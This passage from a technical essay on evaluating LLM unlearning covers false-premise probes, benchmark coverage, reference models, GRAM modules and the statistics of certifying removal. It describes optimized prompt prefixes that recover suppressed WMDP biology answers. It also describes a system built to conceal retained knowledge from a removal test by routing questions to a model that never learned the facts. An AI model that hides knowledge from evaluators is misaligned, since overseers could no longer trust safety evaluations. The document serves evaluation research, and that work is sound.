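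An optimized prompt can have the same effect. Łucki and colleagues used an automated search to find a 100-token prefix that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000 and can carry $\log_2 32{,}000 \approx 15$ bits, so the whole prefix can carry about 1,500 bits. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so the right answers to 55% of 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits. Feng and colleagues conclude that the prefix itself may have contained enough information to produce the answers.

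But a prefix can have room for the answers without containing them. The search used fewer than ten questions, so all it could have learned about the others is what they have in common with those few. Feng and colleagues' other experiment is more persuasive. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test answers, used that copy and seven questions to search for a prefix, and gave the prefix to the original model. The original model had never unlearned anything, yet its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix might have carried information about the answers or just helped a small model handle multiple choice. Either way, a similar gain in an unlearned model need not mean that it has recovered forgotten facts.

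A false premise supplies much less. Suppose the reference model gives the false value a probability $q$. Ruling that value out multiplies the probability of every other answer by $1/(1-q)$, which amounts to

$$I = -\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of information in favor of the true answer. If Marta Quintela could equally well come from any of 100 cities, ruling out Lima supplies about 0.015 bits, while identifying the right city takes 6.6.

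A researcher who chooses the premise after seeing the replies can inject much more information. Reporting the best of 100 premises can add up to $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, enough to pick out the city. Feng and colleagues recommend that every evaluation disclose an "injection budget". For false premises, the budget stays close to zero if the researcher fixes the wording in advance and draws the false value at random.

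### Scores that depend on the answer format

The second principle matters because one model can pass in one format and fail in another. With an optimized prefix, a model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the WMDP biology questions but answered only 26.3% correctly in its own words. Further training also restored accuracy much more on letters than on written-out answers, particularly after NPO. Shone and Dunlap found the opposite in many of their cybersecurity models, which ranked the written-out answers correctly but did badly on letters, so neither format is a safe substitute for the other.

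The ranking of unlearning methods can change with the evaluation. Feng and colleagues looked for the shortest prompt that would make a model produce the right answer, and counted a success if that prompt was below a set length. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU lowered the success rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

They recommend reporting leakage separately for each format. For false premises, this means testing presuppositions, suppositions and false documents separately, and reading full replies if the model will be a chatbot. They also suggest memorization tests as a demanding standard. If a very short prompt makes a model reproduce a long text it was supposed to forget, the model almost certainly still stores that text, but a failure to reproduce it is inconclusive.

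### What the benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks ask about forgotten and retained subjects in separate prompts, but real questions can involve both. A question about Botox as a migraine treatment concerns both ordinary medicine and a toxin that could be used as a weapon, so it is unclear how a model that has unlearned biological weapons should answer it. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) designed the BLUR benchmark around this kind of overlap. One of its tests puts two questions in the same prompt, such as what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and what Iorek Byrnison's kingdom is called in another series of novels. A model that has unlearned Harry Potter should still answer the second question.

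After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, replies to retained questions had an overlap of 0.31 with the original model's answers when the questions were asked alone, and 0.14 when they were paired with a forgotten question. For famous people, the overlap fell from 0.25 to 0.09. These drops probably overstate the damage, because the study does not report how much the original model's own replies changed when it had to answer two questions at once.

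In another test, the researchers replaced wrong options in ordinary exam questions with terms from the forget set. One algebra question offered the name of a viral protein as a possible answer. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the accuracy of gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than two points. A false premise that names a forgotten subject could disrupt an RMU model in the same way, and asking for a retained fact in the same prompt would reveal this. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* similarly tests retained facts that are closely related to the forget set, as well as general ones.

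Benchmarks also cover little of the text that a model is supposed to forget. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Chaos to Clarity* for MUSE, which tests forgetting with 100 questions on news articles and 100 on books. Their program, LUCID, extracts facts from the text as links between two named things, then discards any facts that also appear in the retain set.

| | News | Books |
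|---|---|---|
| Facts in the forget set | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Covered by MUSE's questions | 193 (0.78%) | 2,922 (7.11%) |
| Facts not also in the retain set | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Covered by MUSE's questions | 102 (0.60%) | 473 (1.74%) |

Eighty-four percent of the book facts that MUSE's questions covered were ones the model was allowed to keep. The counts are rough because a manual check found that only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the extracted book facts were accurate.

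Jiang and colleagues then generated 69,609 news questions. The model before unlearning reproduced 4,688 of the answers in full, compared with 33 for MUSE's questions. They call this a 142-fold increase in detection power. But the model reproduced the answers to 6.7% of LUCID's questions and 33% of MUSE's, so LUCID found more cases because it had far more questions. Removing the shared facts was more informative. For one model unlearned with gradient ascent, it cut the share of answers reproduced from 10.5% to 5.3%.

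Thin coverage is a bigger problem for claims of complete removal than for estimates of an average leak rate. A researcher who picks 100 questions at random can estimate the average about equally well for 25,000 facts as for 1,000, but can't show that none of the 25,000 remains.

### Models that never learned the facts

A researcher can measure how often a probe gives false alarms by trying it on a model that never learned the facts. *SHRED* (2026) lists TOFU, MUSE and Hubble as benchmarks that provide such a model. Yoon and colleagues note that RWKU and WMDP don't include one.

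| Benchmark | What the model should forget | When it learned this | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | A later round of training | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles and books | A later round of training | Yes |
| Hubble | Passages inserted into the training data | Original training | Yes |
| RWKU | Famous people | Original training | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Original training | No |

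Facts learned in a brief final round of training may be unusually easy to remove, so it is important to also test the removal of facts learned in a model's original training. *Hubble* (2025) presents models whose original training included inserted passages, and matching models whose training did not. In tests of RMU and two other methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, no method brought the model's performance on the inserted text to the level of the matching model while preserving its other abilities.

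For hazardous biology, the closest thing to a reference model comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered data. The stronger filter removed every document flagged by a list of key terms, about 8% of the total, while the weaker one used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering did not reduce general abilities, and accuracy on WMDP questions without answer options was near chance.

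The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with earlier safeguards had. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on the target subject. A relearning test should show this contrast if it can distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge.

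Tests on the filtered models also showed that one probe gives false alarms. When O'Brien and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activations to draw out correct answers, accuracy rose on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without options. They suspect that the adjustment taught the models general tricks for multiple choice. On an ordinary unlearned model, someone could easily mistake the same rise for recovered knowledge.

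*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which could provide an even closer comparison. GRAM adds a small module to each layer of a network for every sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the network learns from it only part of the time. Switching that module off should remove the network's knowledge of virology. A researcher could then ask the same network about a false premise with the module on and off, changing nothing else.

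The GRAM experiments measured knowledge of a subject as the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would have given the same loss on it. In a test on children's stories, a model whose training data excluded one topic scored 0.65 on that topic, and GRAM with the topic's module turned off scored 0.61. Neither score is close to zero, because stories on other topics teach much of the same language. The first model's score is therefore the baseline, like the guess rate on a quiz. On scientific text, GRAM resisted about half a million tokens of further training roughly as well as data filtering did, while the same training mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method applied after the original training.

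Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies the method when it describes the general weights as frozen while a module learns. In the main experiment on scientific text, those weights also learned from about half the sensitive batches. Some knowledge could remain after the module is removed, and a researcher would need to check for it before using GRAM as a reference. Filtering has a similar weakness. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half the data, filtering scored 0.85 on the excluded subjects and GRAM scored 0.60. The experiments measured loss on whole texts, not answers about single facts, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models.

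### Certifying removal without a reference model

A model can give almost the same outputs as a reference model and still hold knowledge the reference model lacks. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs almost matched. When both models were then trained on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A newly initialized network that had imitated the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the extra speed must have come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights.

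Showing removal is even harder without a reference model. Yang and Yeung tried to build a certificate of removal that did not need one, and tested it on 820 unlearned models in 45 training setups. To pass, a model had to respond to the forgotten facts as it did to facts it had never learned, and keep its loss on the retained facts below a fixed limit. After the researchers taught it the forgotten facts again, it also had to behave nearly the same as the original model on everything else.

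Only three of the 820 models passed, but the reference model passed in just one of the 45 setups, so the fixed limits were too strict to be informative. Yang and Yeung then set new limits from the reference model's own scores and the variation among retrained copies. With these limits, 38 unlearned models passed, 29 of them from the family whose copies varied most. However, this version of the certificate depends on the reference model it was supposed to replace.

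Models that matched the reference model on the phrasings used in unlearning still assigned too much probability to the forgotten facts in new phrasings. The average gap was 2.82 nats, about three times the typical variation between retrained models. Other evaluations should therefore test phrasings that were not used in unlearning.

The other concerns the number of control facts. Suppose a researcher ranks $m$ forgotten facts together with $n$ facts that the model never learned. The smallest p-value the test can produce is

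$$p_{\min} = 1 \Big/ \binom{m+n}{m} .$$

With four unlearned facts and four never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 models at a time, which required a p-value of at most 1/400, so the test could not have rejected any model, however much it retained. With 16 never-learned facts, the minimum fell to 1/4,845, which is low enough to reject a model. Control facts take almost no effort to invent, so there is little excuse for using too few.

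Even a powerful test of this kind can miss deliberate concealment. Yang and Yeung built a system that sent questions naming a forgotten subject to a model that had never learned the facts, and all other questions to a model that had learned them. Their comparison with never-learned facts missed the concealment in 10 of 45 setups. They argue that no finite set of questions can rule out every such disguise. Someone who could inspect the whole system would find the second model immediately.

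### An evaluation that includes false premises

These results suggest how to run the missing experiment. The facts should concern roughly a thousand invented novelists, with each birthplace drawn at random from 100 cities, so that a random guess would be right about 1% of the time. Half of the novelists would form the forget set. The biographies would go into the original training data, as Hubble's passages did. Nothing in the retain set would imply a forgotten birthplace. Several hundred more novelists, invented the same way, would appear in no training data.

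The evaluation needs the original model, the unlearned model and several reference models trained with different random seeds. It also needs a deliberately suppressed model, like the ones Yang and Yeung built, that still has all the facts in its weights. If the tests find nothing in the suppressed model, finding nothing in the unlearned model would be weak evidence of removal.

Every model would get the same question, "Where was Marta Quintela born?", and the same instruction to rely on its own knowledge and correct any mistakes. Only the sentence before the question would change.

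| Prompt | Sentence before the question | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Whether ordinary questions bring out the fact |
| False premise | "Quintela was born in Lima." | Whether a contradiction brings it out |
| Irrelevant statement | "Quintela's publisher has an office in Lima." | Whether extra text and names do the same |
| True premise | "Quintela was born in Lisbon." | Whether the model can still state the answer, and whether it rejects true statements too |

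Lima would be a random draw from the other 99 cities, excluding any false answer used in overwriting. The researcher would fix all the prompts in advance and take the same number of samples from each model.

Let $L_M(p)$ be the share of facts for which model $M$ names the true city after prompt $p$, with $U$ for the unlearned model and $R$ for the reference model. The residual knowledge that a prompt brings out, and the part of it due to the contradiction, are

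$$K(p) = L_U(p) - L_R(p), \qquad C = K(\text{false}) - K(\text{irrelevant}) .$$

In an invented example, the unlearned model names the true city for 14% of the facts after a false premise and 6% after an irrelevant statement, while the reference model does so for 1% after either. Subtracting the reference rate leaves 13 percentage points of residual knowledge after the false premise and 5 after the irrelevant statement, so the contradiction accounts for 8 points. The log-odds measure $D$, calculated on the same prompts, would detect preferences too weak to appear in replies.

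The last step is relearning. The researcher would train copies of the unlearned and reference models on four fifths of the forgotten facts at several learning rates, as Deeb and Roger did, and then repeat all four prompts for the remaining fifth.

### How many facts it would take

Suppose an unlearned model answers 40 independent questions and leaks nothing. If its true leak rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{40}$. The highest rate that the result cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

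$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072 .$$

A model that leaks on none of the 40 questions could still leak up to 7.2% of such facts. If it leaks on one, the upper limit rises to about 11%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 questions without a leak, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) applies the same bound to repeated replies to one prompt. Forty clean replies to the plain question about Quintela put an upper bound on the chance that the next reply to that question leaks, but not on the chance of a leak when the question is reworded or asks about another novelist.

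The questions also have to be independent. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions, but they concern only two authors. In the extreme case where all the facts about an author survive or disappear together, there are only two independent observations, and the upper limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/2} \approx 78\%$. The proposed evaluation therefore tests one fact about each of many novelists.

Showing that an unlearned model matches the reference model takes more data. Let $g$ be the guess rate and $d$ the largest difference the researcher is willing to ignore. For an 80% chance of confirming a true match at 95% confidence, the number of facts needed for each model is roughly

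$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \cdot 2g(1-g)}{d^2} .$$

A guess rate of 1% and a tolerance of 2 percentage points require about 420 facts. A guess rate of 16.9%, which Reisizadeh and colleagues measured for TOFU's reference model, requires about 6,000 at the same tolerance, more than the 4,000 questions in the dataset. The fifth held back for relearning would also have to be this large, unless the researcher repeats the procedure with each fifth held out in turn.

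### What the results would mean

The table shows how to interpret the main patterns. It assumes that the original model knew the facts.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The unlearned model matches the reference models on every prompt and after relearning, and the same tests expose the deliberately suppressed model | Removal |
| The unlearned model fails plain questions but beats the reference models after a false premise, in repeated samples or after relearning | Suppression |
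| The unlearned model can't repeat the true city even when the prompt states it | Neither, because the model is damaged |
| The reference models answer about as often as the original model | Neither, because the models can guess or deduce the facts |
| The tests find nothing in the deliberately suppressed model | Neither, because the tests are too weak |

"Matches" here means that the confidence interval for the difference lies within the chosen tolerance. Removal is the only conclusion in the table that a later test could overturn, because a new probe might find facts that these probes missed. If a model beats several reference models on hundreds of unguessable facts, that result already shows that it holds some knowledge of them.

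If suppression pushed the true answers below a guess rate of 1%, the drop would be hard to see in the replies. But $D$ would be negative across the forget set and stay near zero for the novelists who appeared in no training data.

The experiment would also test whether a false premise works as a probe. If relearning recovers many birthplaces but $C$ is near zero, the facts were still in the model and contradicting them did not help reveal them. If $C$ is clearly positive, a false premise brings out knowledge that extra text does not, which would give an outsider who can only write prompts a useful test.

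A developer can't train several reference copies of a frontier model, but could include a few hundred invented biographies in its training data and keep a matching set out. The guess rate would be how often the model correctly answers questions about the excluded biographies. This would show how well a method removes planted facts from the model people use. It would be weaker evidence that the method can remove knowledge of a famous person or a branch of virology, which the model learned from thousands of documents.

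### How much proof each use needs

Someone using a hosted service can usually only send prompts, so suppression may be enough. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* similarly treats suppression as adequate, under standard conditions, against people without access to the weights, and only true forgetting as adequate against everyone. The evidence for a hosted service should therefore be a low leak rate across realistic and hostile prompts, including false premises, with many samples of each.

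How low the leak rate must be depends on the number of users. If 0.1% of replies leak a fact, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten leaks. A service that lets customers train the model needs relearning tests too. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the prompt contained a relevant passage, so removal may not protect anyone if the model can search the web.

Releasing weights openly requires much stronger evidence, since anyone can retrain, round or edit them and the developer can't take them back. Prompt tests alone are nearly irrelevant here. A reasonable standard is that recovering the knowledge should take as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Lee and colleagues tested this with Korean. They propose training a new or partly randomized network to imitate the unlearned model. In their small experiments, the strongest setting of this method resisted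 relearning as well as a model trained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

Meeting that standard would still not make a model safe to release. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP datasets and evaluations cost over $200,000 to make. They leave open how much that would hinder a determined attacker.

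A legal duty to erase applies to particular data, so a low leak rate doesn't directly show that the duty has been met. Yoon and colleagues argue that a claim of deletion needs a comparison with a model retrained without the data. Xu and colleagues note that a forget set chosen for convenience may leave out other records that contributed. Yang and Yeung say that their certificate doesn't support any claim about the right to erasure.

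Statistical tests also provide little evidence that one person's data was removed. If a model holds ten independent facts about someone and leaks none of them when asked once about each, the 95% upper confidence limit on its leak rate is still 26%. A large evaluation can show that a method usually works, but not that it worked for a particular person. The best evidence would be a record showing that the developer retrained the affected parts of the model without that person's data, which is possible with a method like SISA if the developer set it up before training.

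The three uses can call for different behavior. Hu and colleagues point out that a model that matches a retrained one may make things up about the forgotten subject, while a stock "I don't know" may reveal that something has been removed. A hosted service could reasonably prefer the stock reply. For a person who asked for her data to be erased, an invented birthplace and a conspicuous refusal are both bad, and the retrained model's behavior is not necessarily what she wanted.
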